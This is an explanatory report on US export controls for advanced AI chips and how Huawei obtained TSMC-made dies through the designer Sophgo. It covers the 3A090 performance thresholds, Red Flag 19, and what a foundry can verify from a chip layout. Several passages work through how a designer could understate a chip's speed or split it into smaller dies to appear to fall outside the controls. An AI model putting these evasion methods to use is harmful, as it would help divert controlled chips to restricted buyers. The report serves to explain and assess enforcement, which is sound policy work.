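# How Chinese companies obtained advanced chips through contract chipmakers, and whether vetting chip designers prevents it

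## How an advanced chip is ordered, made and brought under US export controls

A foundry, or contract chipmaker, makes computer chips that other companies design. The largest is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose customers include Nvidia, Apple and AMD. TSMC also made chips for the Chinese electronics company Huawei until US export controls cut Huawei off in 2020. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the supply of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, including chips that foreign foundries make with American technology. Huawei nevertheless obtained more than two million AI processor dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) from TSMC through another customer, the chip designer Sophgo. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, has since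 changed what a foundry must check before it ships chips and whose statements it may rely on.

How much a foundry can check depends on its place in the supply chain. It makes one part of a product that another company designed, and a third company often finishes it.

### From the design file to the finished chip

A hypothetical company with no factory of its own is designing an AI processor for data centres. Its engineers decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have, which number formats those units will handle and how fast they will run. They then turn the circuit into a layout, a file that describes every shape on every layer of the chip.

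Before they can draw that layout, they have to choose a process node, one generation of a foundry's manufacturing technology. Node names such as 16 nm or 5 nm once referred to a length on the chip and are now mostly labels, but a smaller number still means that more transistors, the tiny switches that make up a circuit, fit on each square millimetre. For each node, the foundry gives its customers a process design kit, a set of files describing what the factory can build. *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026) reports that TSMC has released version 0.9 of the kit for its coming A14 node, a sign that the process is broadly ready for customers to design on.

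A chip's node is a poor guide to its purpose. The 16 and 14 nm nodes are about a decade old, and smartphones, televisions and cars are among the products whose chips depend on them (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). AI processors can be made on the same production line.

Once the layout is finished, the designer sends the file to the foundry and orders wafers, discs of silicon usually 300 mm across. The foundry makes a set of masks from the layout, projects their patterns onto the wafer with light, and builds up the circuit layer by layer over several months. If the invented processor's die measures 640 square millimetres, which is large, each wafer holds roughly 80 whole dies. By now the foundry knows the node, the die size and the number of wafers, but not necessarily what will happen to the dies next.

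A die must be packaged before it can go into a server. A packaging company, which US rules call an OSAT ("outsourced semiconductor assembly and test"), cuts the wafer into dies, mounts one or more of them on a base that carries power and signals, seals the assembly and tests it. Most leading AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the package. HBM is a stack of memory dies placed right beside the processor so that data reaches the arithmetic units fast enough to keep them in use. Some foundries also do packaging. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are among the approved packaging companies listed in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the January 2025 regulation better known as the foundry due diligence rule.

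If the foundry does not package the chips, it ships wafers or dies to the packaging plant the designer has chosen, often in another country. A memory maker ships HBM stacks to the same plant. The packaging company then sends the finished chips to the designer or, on the designer's instructions, directly to a server maker. Each of these shipments can count as an export, a "reexport" from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a country, and any of them can require a licence.

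Information about a chip is split among the companies that design, make and package it. The designer knows how fast the chip will run and usually who will buy it. The packaging company knows how many dies and how much memory go into each package. The foundry knows its silicon well, but it has to decide whether it is allowed to ship that silicon when the finished chip doesn't yet exist.

### Why US rules apply to a factory in Taiwan

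BIS gives military reasons for the controls. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first rule in the series, cited China's defence modernisation and its strategy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian technology serves the armed forces. In the January 2025 rule, BIS said that AI models can improve the design of weapons of mass destruction, autonomous weapons and conventional arms, and can make military decisions faster and more accurate. Developing these models takes the processing power of advanced chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule of November 2026, adds cyber-espionage and disinformation to the reasons. In the main objection to the controls, critics including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang argue that a ban on sales leaves the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers and encourages them to catch up, so that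 the United States loses revenue now and influence later. The strength of this objection depends on how soon Chinese factories can produce comparable chips in quantity. BIS held in January 2025 that exceeding its original thresholds without American technology was extremely challenging, and Huawei's use of TSMC suggests that Chinese production was not meeting its needs at the time.

TSMC comes under these controls because of the tools it uses. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad is subject to US export rules if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is such a product. Foundries use American machines to deposit and etch the layers of a chip, and designers use American software to lay out most advanced chips. BIS holds that making chips at advanced nodes requires US technology,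 software and tools. If that is right, the rule covers the output of every foundry working at that level, whatever the customer's nationality.

Whether a chip subject to US rules needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and who will receive it. In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to send chips above a performance threshold to China, and a year later it extended the requirement to more countries. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which imposed a worldwide requirement, but it never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

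Since 19 November 2026, the US licence requirement for advanced computing chips has covered more countries than China, but not the whole world. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the chips need a licence for three groups of countries, including Country Group D:5. That group contains the countries under a US arms embargo, among them China and, for export-control purposes, Hong Kong. BIS has added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a risk that chips sent there will be re-exported, although companies with a US headquarters or parent can qualify for an exemption in those five countries. Chips also need a licence if they are going to a company, anywhere in the world, that has its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. According to the same analysis,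 BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. A powerful chip made in Taiwan therefore stays under US jurisdiction even when its first destination requires no licence.

BIS also controls exports to named parties through the Entity List. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (BIS, 2026) restates the legal basis, a 2018 statute that allows the government to list foreign persons it considers a threat to US national security or foreign policy and to restrict what anyone may send them. For certain listed companies, a separate version of the foreign direct product rule extends the restriction to chips made abroad. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. In October 2023 BIS added 13 Chinese entities involved in developing advanced chips and applied the restriction on foreign-made chips to them too.

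The Entity List can block shipments of even ordinary chips, because it applies regardless of how powerful they are. But it lists companies by name, and a listed company can order through another company. In September 2025, BIS tried to partly address this by extending the controls to affiliates of listed companies, broadly those at least half owned by listed companies. It suspended the rule two months later and has now prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. For now, a parent's listing does not automatically cover a subsidiary with a different name.

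### Measuring a chip against the thresholds

If a company is not on the list, whether it needs a licence for a chip depends on how powerful the chip is. The limits are set in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the US catalogue of controlled goods. BIS rewrote the entry in October 2023 (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, Federal Register, 2023) after learning that some chips outside the original limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. Paragraph .a of the rewritten entry covers the most powerful chips, and paragraph .b covers a tier below them.

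The definitions and thresholds below come from the full entry as BIS reprinted it in February 2025, in a correction with the same title as the foundry due diligence rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The entry's worldwide licence requirement ended with the AI Diffusion Rule, but none of the changes Morrison Foerster lists for November 2026 alters the performance figures.

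The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip**

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation computes A × B + C, and running a neural network consists mostly of repeating this operation. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the larger of the two numbers being multiplied. Chips usually handle 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length puts both on one scale. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800.

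Two further provisions are meant to keep the TPP figure accurate. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts. Some processors can skip the zeros in a calculation, which lets their makers advertise a higher speed, but TPP is based on the rate without that shortcut.

The second measure relates computing power to the amount of silicon:

**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres**

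If the rules limited only TPP, a designer could split one powerful processor into several small ones, each below the limit, and the buyer could reconnect them in the data centre. A density limit can catch these chips because each has a lot of computing power for its size. The applicable area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the raised, three-dimensional kind that foundries generally use from the 16 and 14 nm nodes onward. A designer therefore cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process.

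A chip falls under 3A090.a if it has

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more together with a performance density of 5.92 or more.

Paragraph .b covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Suppose the invented processor, which has a 640-square-millimetre die, performs at most 120 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and no other format gives a higher TPP. Its TPP is 2 × 120 × 16 = 3,840, which is below 4,800, but its performance density is 3,840 ÷ 640 = 6.0, which brings it under 3A090.a by the second route. The table compares this result with the results when the designer understates the speed and when a package contains three slower dies.

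| Invented chip for data centres | MacTOPS at 16 bits | TPP | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One die, true figure | 120 | 3,840 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| Same die, speed understated by a tenth | 108 | 3,456 | 5.4 | 3A090.b |
| Same die, speed understated by half | 60 | 1,920 | 3.0 | Neither |
| Three dies in one package, each truly running at 60 | 180 | 5,760 | 3.0 | 3A090.a |

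Reporting half of this chip's true speed is therefore enough to make it appear to fall outside both paragraphs. In the last row, the die is described truthfully. Each die on its own is outside the entry, and the finished product comes under 3A090.a only because someone combined three of them, possibly in a plant that the foundry has never dealt with.

Neither paragraph applies to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker has not designed or marketed it for data centres. A designer could therefore avoid the entry by reporting the true TPP of 3,840 but describing the invented processor as a part for cars or games consoles.

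BIS also uses TPP to decide on licence applications. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), it reviews applications to export certain chips from the United States to China case by case, subject to conditions, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including Nvidia's H200. The TPP ceiling is more than four times the 3A090.a threshold, so a chip well above that threshold might still get a licence. The change does not help a foundry shipping from Taiwan, because BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences for chips shipped to China from a third country.

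### Dependence on the designer's figures

A foundry can measure the area of a die, but peak speed depends on the designer's choices of arithmetic units, number formats and clock rate. The control list also relies on the designer's account, since BIS assumes MacTOPS to be the highest value that the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure for the chip. This is reasonable in ordinary trade, where designers compete on speed and want to advertise the highest number they can defend. But a designer who is secretly working for a buyer in China has a motive to understate the speed, and a chip that is still on order may have no public brochure to compare with what the foundry has been told.

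BIS conceded much of this in January 2025. It wrote that companies trying to divert chips may misrepresent the chips' performance in ways a foundry would struggle to detect, that a foundry's contract with its customer may forbid it to analyse the design file, and that the file is hard to interpret even when the foundry is allowed to open it. By then, BIS had seen persistent attempts to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. It concluded that the rules should rely more on what manufacturers can verify, namely the node and the transistor count. It has since presumed that an advanced logic chip leaving a foundry belongs in 3A090.a unless a source BIS accepts shows otherwise.

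A chip's speed is much easier to measure once the chip is finished. For H200-class exports to China, BIS requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment against the exporter's figures. A foundry has to decide earlier, when it has wafers ready to ship and the customer's datasheet. Checking the Entity List does not help if the customer is not on it, and Sophgo placed the order for the TSMC-made dies that reached Huawei.

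## How Huawei got chips from TSMC through the designer Sophgo

### Huawei loses its foundry

Huawei was quick to use TSMC's advanced processes while it could. In 2018 Huawei and Apple became the first two companies to launch 7 nm smartphone processors, within weeks of each other. In mid-2019 Huawei launched the Ascend 910, a 7 nm AI processor designed by its subsidiary HiSilicon and manufactured by TSMC. Allen (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that Nvidia had no 7 nm AI processor on sale until 2020. Huawei also had a domestic market, because the Chinese Communist Party had ordered government agencies and many state-owned enterprises to replace all foreign technology within three years.

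Huawei could not meet that demand. The US government tightened its restrictions on the company in 2020, and TSMC stated in its 2024 annual report that it had stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020. BIS then tried to prevent all other Chinese designers of powerful AI chips from using TSMC, through rules issued in October 2022 and October 2023.

That left Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced foundry. SMIC has made 7 nm chips since July 2021, but export controls left it short of American machines for etching, depositing and inspecting the layers of a chip, so it struggled to make them in quantity. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, a wafer holds roughly 80 dies of the Ascend 910B,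 the successor to the 910, but only about 16 worked fully at SMIC. SMIC was processing about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, and Huawei's phone processors took up part of that capacity.

### Sophgo's order and the teardown

Sophgo is a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining equipment. Sophgo was not on the Entity List at the time, so it could order from TSMC as long as the chips stayed below the US performance thresholds. One of its orders was for a 7 nm die. TSMC produced the die that reached Huawei in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

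TechInsights, a Canadian research firm that takes electronic products apart, exposed the arrangement in the autumn of 2024. It dismantled an Ascend 910B, which contains several dies in one package, and found that one of them came from TSMC. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) made the finding public on 22 October, citing sources who described an unreleased TechInsights report.

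A few days earlier, the news site The Information had already reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had made smartphone or AI chips for Huawei. According to Taipei Times (2024), TSMC responded on 18 October that it had a "robust and comprehensive" system for complying with export controls and would act promptly if it had reason to suspect a problem.

That same month, TSMC told the US and Taiwanese authorities that one type of chip it had made for a customer might have gone to a restricted company or into that company's product, as it later disclosed in its annual report. According to Chinascope's summary of a Chinese-language broadcast report, TSMC had already heard about the discovery when it gave this notice. If that order of events is right, TSMC learned of the diversion from outsiders who had opened a finished Huawei product, and its own checks had missed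 it throughout the time it was making the dies.

TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo. The die Sophgo had ordered was identical to the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024), which relays a Reuters report. In a statement that TechPowerUp quotes, Sophgo denied "any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei" and said it had given TSMC a detailed report on its own investigation.

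This denial is hard to reconcile with the physical evidence. Smugglers can divert a finished processor such as Nvidia's to almost any buyer, because it works in any suitable server. A bare die, however, needs a package, memory and software designed for it, and the die Sophgo ordered fitted Huawei's flagship AI product. Even if an intermediary unknown to Sophgo got the dies to Huawei, that would not explain why Sophgo ordered Huawei's design.

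Nobody has publicly documented how the design got to Sophgo. TechSpot, citing Reuters, states that Huawei gave its blueprints to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC. This is plausible, but the April 2025 Reuters report, republished by Claims Journal (2025), states only that Sophgo's order matched the die in Huawei's processor. The CSIS study refers to Huawei "shell companies" in the plural, so other firms may have taken part. It also cites an unnamed Taiwanese official who told the *New York Times* that the chips had ended up with Huawei.

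In August 2025 TechInsights (2025) announced that it had completed its first analyses of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's next AI processor. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that the 910C also contained TSMC silicon. TSMC responded that this was the die TechInsights had examined in October 2024 and that it had not been made more recently, which would mean Huawei was still using old stock.

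### The response from Washington

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips to China if they were made at 7 nm or below and could be used for AI. The order applied based on the type of chip and its destination, so TSMC had to withhold these chips even from Chinese customers it had no reason to suspect.

In January 2025, about three months after TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, the department added Sophgo to the Entity List. The listing made it harder for Sophgo to find another supplier that uses American technology, but could not recover dies already delivered.

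The department was also investigating TSMC. On 8 April 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The sources based this figure on a US rule that allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions that broke the law. Before imposing such a fine, the department usually sends the company a "proposed charging letter" that lists the dates and value of the alleged violations, explains how it would calculate the penalty, and gives the company 30 days to respond. Reuters found no such public action against TSMC, which said it was cooperating.

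There were political reasons both for and against a large penalty. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had promised a "dramatic increase" in enforcement and fines, and Jeffrey Kessler, who now heads BIS, had told senators at his nomination hearing that the reports of TSMC chips reaching Huawei were a huge concern. But TSMC had just announced another $100 billion of investment in the United States, and Washington and Taipei were about to renegotiate their trading relationship. BIS had also settled an earlier case for much less than the maximum. In 2023 Seagate, a maker of hard disk drives, paid $300 million for shipping more than $1.1 billion worth of drives to Huawei, which was about 27 per cent of their value. At the same rate, a company that had sold $500 million worth of wafers would pay about $136 million.

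Several later accounts treat the $1 billion penalty as a fact. Eight days after the Reuters report, Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (2025), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion". Notebookcheck wrote that TSMC "got fined" that amount. A later ranking of BIS penalties is evidence against this. In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay just over $252 million for unlicensed shipments to SMIC. *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026), a note by the law firm Fenwick, ranks this as the second-highest penalty in BIS's history, behind Seagate's $300 million. It would have ranked third if TSMC had already paid $1 billion.

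In its annual report for 2025, published in 2026, TSMC listed one material legal proceeding, a patent dispute, and stated that it was party to no others. No export-control penalty against TSMC was reported between then and early December 2026. The investigation may still be open, because a company need not list a government inquiry among its legal proceedings if the inquiry has not led to charges.

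### How many dies, and how many processors

In March 2025, the think tank CSIS reported that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and Huawei had all of them. CSIS does not explain how the officials counted. They may have had good records, because TSMC had been answering the authorities' requests for information and documents since October 2024.

SemiAnalysis gave a higher figure in April 2025, when Patel and colleagues wrote that TSMC had provided 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. The total probably comes from the firm's own model of the data-centre market, as the article's charts do, so outsiders cannot easily check it. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, had already told Reuters that TSMC made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they had likely ended up with Huawei.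 Heim and SemiAnalysis may have relied on some of the same information, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent estimates would be.

The two totals are compatible because the officials gave CSIS only a lower limit. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, gives a figure of more than three million, but it counts dies that TSMC made for Chinese companies' AI efforts in general. Only some of that production broke US rules.

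The number of processors Huawei could build from these dies depends on the model, because a 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two. Industry sources also told CSIS that only about 75 per cent of 910Cs survived packaging. The table applies these figures to both estimates.

| Source of estimate | Dies | If all went into 910Bs | If all went into 910Cs | 910Cs left if a quarter fail in packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
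| CSIS, from officials | 2.0 million or more | 2.0 million | 1.0 million | 750,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2.9 million | 2.9 million | 1.45 million | about 1.09 million |

SemiAnalysis's mix uses every die, 800,000 for the 910Bs and 2.1 million for the 910Cs, so it leaves no room for packaging failures. If a quarter of the 910Cs failed, Huawei would have about 790,000 of them and roughly 1.6 million processors in total. For comparison, Nvidia reportedly shipped 1 million H20s to China in 2024. The H20 is a reduced-performance processor that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

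Tom's Hardware disputed the CSIS account soon after it came out, saying that SMIC made the compute dies for both the 910B and the 910C and that the 910C has only one compute die. Later evidence contradicts this. TechInsights had found TSMC silicon in a 910B and then, according to Notebookcheck, in a 910C. The research group Epoch AI describes the 910C as having two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. The CSIS conversion from dies to processors therefore holds.

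### What the dies cost

The widely repeated figure of about $500 million for the wafers seems to come from the SemiAnalysis article of 16 April 2025, in which Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei had bought roughly that amount of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo. They named no source. The figure is exactly half of the $1 billion penalty that Reuters had reported eight days earlier, and a fine can be at most twice the value of the transactions. The article also links the two numbers by calling the fine only twice what TSMC "profited", although $500 million would be TSMC's revenue from the wafers and its profit would be smaller. SemiAnalysis may have had separate information about the orders, or it may have worked backwards from the penalty, so the penalty report does not independently confirm the price.

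If $500 million is about right, the average cost per die follows from the two estimates of quantity:

- $500 million ÷ 2.9 million dies ≈ $172 per die
- $500 million ÷ 2.0 million dies = $250 per die

At 80 dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies would fill about 36,000 wafers at roughly $13,800 each, and 2 million would fill 25,000 wafers at $20,000 each. Some dies on every wafer are faulty, so TSMC must have processed more wafers than this, which would lower the price per wafer but not change the cost per delivered die.

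The two dies in a 910C would have cost Huawei between $345 and $500, plus whatever Sophgo or anyone else charged for arranging the order. Allen put the market price of leading AI chips at $25,000 to $60,000 each. A finished processor also needs memory, packaging and years of design work, and the 910C is less capable than the chips at the top of that range. Even so, Huawei could have paid several times TSMC's price for the dies and still had an affordable processor, which leaves a lot of money to reward a company willing to order under its own name. CSIS warned of this temptation when it considered whether a reputable designer might one day order chips for Huawei.

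### What the dies did for Huawei's output

Huawei does not publish production figures for the Ascend line. SemiAnalysis's September 2025 report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 units in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Both totals include processors with SMIC dies.

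By these estimates, a stock of 2.9 million TSMC dies would have been enough for every Ascend processor produced in 2024 and 2025, without any dies from SMIC, and 2 million would have been enough for most of them. The 2025 output required about 1.46 million dies, two for each 910C and one for each of the remaining 152,000 units. The 2024 output required between 507,000 dies, if every unit was a 910B, and about 760,000, if nearly half were 910Cs. The total for both years is therefore between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies, or between 2.4 and 2.8 million if a quarter of the 910Cs failed in packaging.

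SMIC would have had great difficulty supplying as many. With 16 fully working dies on each wafer, it would have needed about 181,000 wafers to match 2.9 million dies from TSMC. That is nine months of its entire 7 nm production at the rate CSIS reported, leaving no capacity for phone processors. Matching 2 million dies would have taken a little over six months. SMIC would actually have needed fewer wafers, since Huawei can sell processors with some faulty sections switched off, but it was also making far fewer Ascend dies at the start of this period than at the end. Patel and colleagues concluded that the "die bank" from TSMC sustained Huawei's Ascend production through 2024 and 2025, and that production would have been much lower without it.

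Huawei's stock of TSMC-made chips gave it time until SMIC could take over. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out within nine months, but also expected SMIC to have enough capacity by the end of the year to replace it. High-bandwidth memory would then be the scarcest part. Huawei had stockpiled this memory too, mostly from Samsung. SemiAnalysis estimated that China had acquired 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and that the Chinese memory maker CXMT would produce only enough in 2026 for another 250,000 to 300,000.

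Losing its supply from TSMC probably also shaped Huawei's next design. The Ascend 950, its main AI chip for 2026, has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 for each of the 910C's. A defect ruins less silicon when the dies are smaller, so more of each wafer is usable. Epoch AI thinks Huawei likely made the change for this reason, because it expected to depend much more on SMIC for the 950 than it had for the 910C.

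Huawei may not have lost access to TSMC entirely. In the September 2025 article, Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed Huawei was still using shell companies to have TSMC make network switches and a data-centre processor, the latter at the more advanced 5 nm node. If they are right, SMIC had more capacity for Ascend dies than its own figures suggest. TSMC's statement about the 910C die is about a different chip, so it neither supports nor contradicts this claim.

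### What TSMC could have noticed

While making the dies, TSMC could see that Sophgo was headquartered in China and was ordering tens of thousands of wafers, and that the die was very large, at about 666 square millimetres. According to Heim, the design was also recognisably for AI, and TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China, given the risk that the dies would go to a restricted company such as Huawei.

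TSMC may have been able to recognise the die from its own records. Tom's Hardware, citing TechInsights, identified it as the original Ascend 910 compute die, which TSMC had manufactured for Huawei between 2019 and September 2020. If so, TSMC could have seen the resemblance by comparing Sophgo's layout with the one in its archive, without knowing anything about the chip's speed. But the identification has little support. CSIS calls the silicon a 910B die, and the same Tom's Hardware article was wrong about which processors contained it. The die was perhaps more likely a close relative of the old one than an exact copy, in which case how easily TSMC could have recognised it depends on how much Huawei had redrawn.

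Tom's Hardware, however, wrote that Huawei had deceived TSMC, and TSMC has described its position in similar terms. In April 2025 it told investors that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the products that contain its chips, which makes it harder to stop business partners and third parties from diverting shipments (Taipei Times, 2025). The size of TSMC's business partly supports this, since it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. Engineers preparing one of those products for manufacture have no particular reason to wonder whether a similar design came from another company five years earlier. TSMC also reported the problem to the authorities and cut Sophgo off within weeks of the discovery, as a deceived company would be expected to do, although by then it had little choice.

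Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis took a much harsher view, calling the affair a "blatant" violation in April 2025 and blaming poor screening in September. Neither article shows that anyone at TSMC knew Huawei was behind the order.

TSMC may have violated two US rules. One barred it from making chips for Huawei, and the other barred it from making certain advanced chips for any customer in China without a licence. TSMC's limited view of the end user is a reasonable defence against the first charge, because Sophgo could have hidden Huawei's involvement from an honest supplier. It does not answer Heim's objection, which concerns the second rule and does not depend on TSMC knowing about Huawei. TSMC knew where Sophgo was based and had the design file. If the die was powerful enough to need a licence, TSMC should have applied for one or turned the order down, whoever the final buyer was.

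TSMC can still argue that it could not tell how powerful the die was. Its responsibility then depends on how much a foundry can work out from a layout and whether such a large die on an advanced node should have made TSMC doubt the customer's figures.

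## The 2023 warning sign and what a foundry can tell from a design

### Red Flag 19

While TSMC was making the dies for Sophgo, BIS gave foundries a way to spot a powerful AI chip without relying on the customer's figures. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security added five "red flags", or warning signs, to its guidance on screening customers. The last of them, Red Flag 19, took effect on 17 November 2023. It arises when a foundry knows that a product it is making, or seeking to make, will contain

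- more than 50 billion transistors, and
- high-bandwidth memory (HBM),

and that the customer has its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. BIS considered it highly likely that such a product needed a licence, whatever the customer had said about its speed.

BIS wanted criteria based on facts that a foundry already knows or can easily determine, and that point strongly to a controlled chip. A fast AI processor needs a great many arithmetic units, and therefore a great many transistors. Some large processors for personal computers have as many, but they rarely use HBM, which is expensive and goes mostly into AI chips and supercomputers.

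A technical note to the red flag gives foundries two ways to estimate the number of transistors on a die. The quick way is to multiply the die's area by the transistor density of the process node. This can greatly overestimate the number, because few designs pack transistors as tightly as the node allows. But if the estimate is below 50 billion, the foundry can be confident that the actual number is too. For borderline cases, the foundry can run standard design-verification software on the layout file to estimate the number directly. A foundry that knows several of its dies will share a package should add up their transistor counts, but it does not have to include dies that another company makes.

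According to BIS, a red flag such as Red Flag 19 does not ban a sale, but a company that encounters one has to investigate and ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination. If that does not settle the matter, the company should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence. The October 2023 rule encouraged foundries to try to resolve the red flag themselves before applying for a licence, and suggested they might start by getting more information from the customer. If the foundry positively determined that the chip was outside the controls, it could go ahead. This works well with an honest customer whose chip is merely large, but a dishonest customer could answer the foundry's questions with the same false figures it had already given.

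The Bureau of Industry and Security also stressed in 2023 that Red Flag 19 applied only if the foundry knew its criteria were met. The bureau's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* explains that several export rules depend on what a company knows about a transaction. Under US export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the government can infer knowledge when a company wilfully avoids the facts. A foundry therefore cannot protect itself by refusing to look at a file on its own servers. But if it ships bare dies to another company for packaging, it may not know whether HBM will be mounted beside them.

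### What a foundry sees before it ships

A foundry knows a chip's node and die area with certainty, because it chose the machines and printed the pattern. Together, the node and area limit how many transistors the chip can have. The area is also a clue to the chip's purpose. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's quad-chiplet rival for Nvidia's Rubin AI GPUs could use packaging tech* gives 858 square millimetres as the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and the die that Sophgo ordered takes up more than three quarters of that. Large dies are expensive, so designers choose them only when they need a lot of circuitry in one piece. The Sophgo die is therefore very unlikely to be a phone chip, but it could be a network switch or a general-purpose server processor.

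The layout file contains much more information. The foundry already has to process it to check that the shapes obey its manufacturing rules and to prepare them for printing. Anyone who displays the file can see large regular structures, such as blocks of memory, rows of identical processor cores and the interfaces along the edges.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* describes photographs of Huawei's dies published by an outsider using the name Kurnalsalts. The compute die of the original Ascend 910 has 32 AI cores, while the 910B's appears to have 25, of a newer type. The original die also has four interfaces for HBM, and a foundry could look for similar blocks in a new customer's layout. The photographs did not show what the newer cores could do, so Tom's Hardware assumed that they ran the same software as the old ones and found it hard to say how they had improved. TSMC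 had the exact layout rather than a photograph, so it should have been able to identify the cores and HBM interfaces at least as well, but it would have had the same difficulty judging the cores' performance.

The foundry learns little more from the masks than from the design file, since they carry the same shapes, one layer at a time. But they do prevent the customer from changing the circuit after the foundry has checked it. Some of the shapes have no electrical function. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, explains that layouts contain "dummy" transistors so that printing, etching and polishing proceed evenly across the die. A transistor count based on the layout can therefore be too high. BIS's 2023 note told foundries to include both active and passive transistors, which may well mean counting the dummies too.

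Once the wafer is finished, the foundry measures small test structures on it to check that its transistors switch as they should. From these measurements, the foundry learns about its own process but hardly anything about the product. The foundry or a specialist test company may also probe each die to separate working ones from faulty ones, normally with a test program that the designer supplies. A die passes if it produces the right outputs at the speed set in the program. A designer can hide the true speed by supplying a program that runs the die slowly, and the test will still catch most defects. Testing doesn't establish the transistor count either. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, only the packaging company can validate it.

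The HBM criterion applies to the finished package, which does not exist when the wafer leaves the factory. The association, which was lobbying for lighter paperwork, argued that before packaging companies receive the wafers, they can describe only the package they plan to build. This is correct, and it applies even more to the foundry, which may not have seen the plan. The foundry can tell from the interfaces in the layout that a die can use HBM, but the designer and the packaging company decide whether it will get any and how many other dies will share the package.

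### Why a layout does not readily give the TPP

Suppose the invented processor from the beginning of this account has 100,000 multiply-accumulate units running at 1.2 gigahertz, each completing one operation per clock cycle. Its true speed is then 100,000 times 1.2 billion, or 120 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 3,840.

To repeat this calculation from the layout, the foundry would first have to find the units. Verification software can turn the shapes back into a list of transistors and the wires between them. But working out that a particular group of several thousand transistors multiplies two numbers takes reverse engineering, which is slow without the designer's description of the circuit. The foundry would also have to work out which number formats the units handle and how many operations they complete per cycle in each, because a chip's TPP is the highest value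 across those formats.

Even a perfect reconstruction would not reveal the clock rate, because that depends on the voltage, the cooling and how much safety margin the designer wants, none of which is in the layout. If the designer of the invented processor declares 0.6 gigahertz instead of 1.2, the chip appears to fall outside entry 3A090, but the layout is the same.

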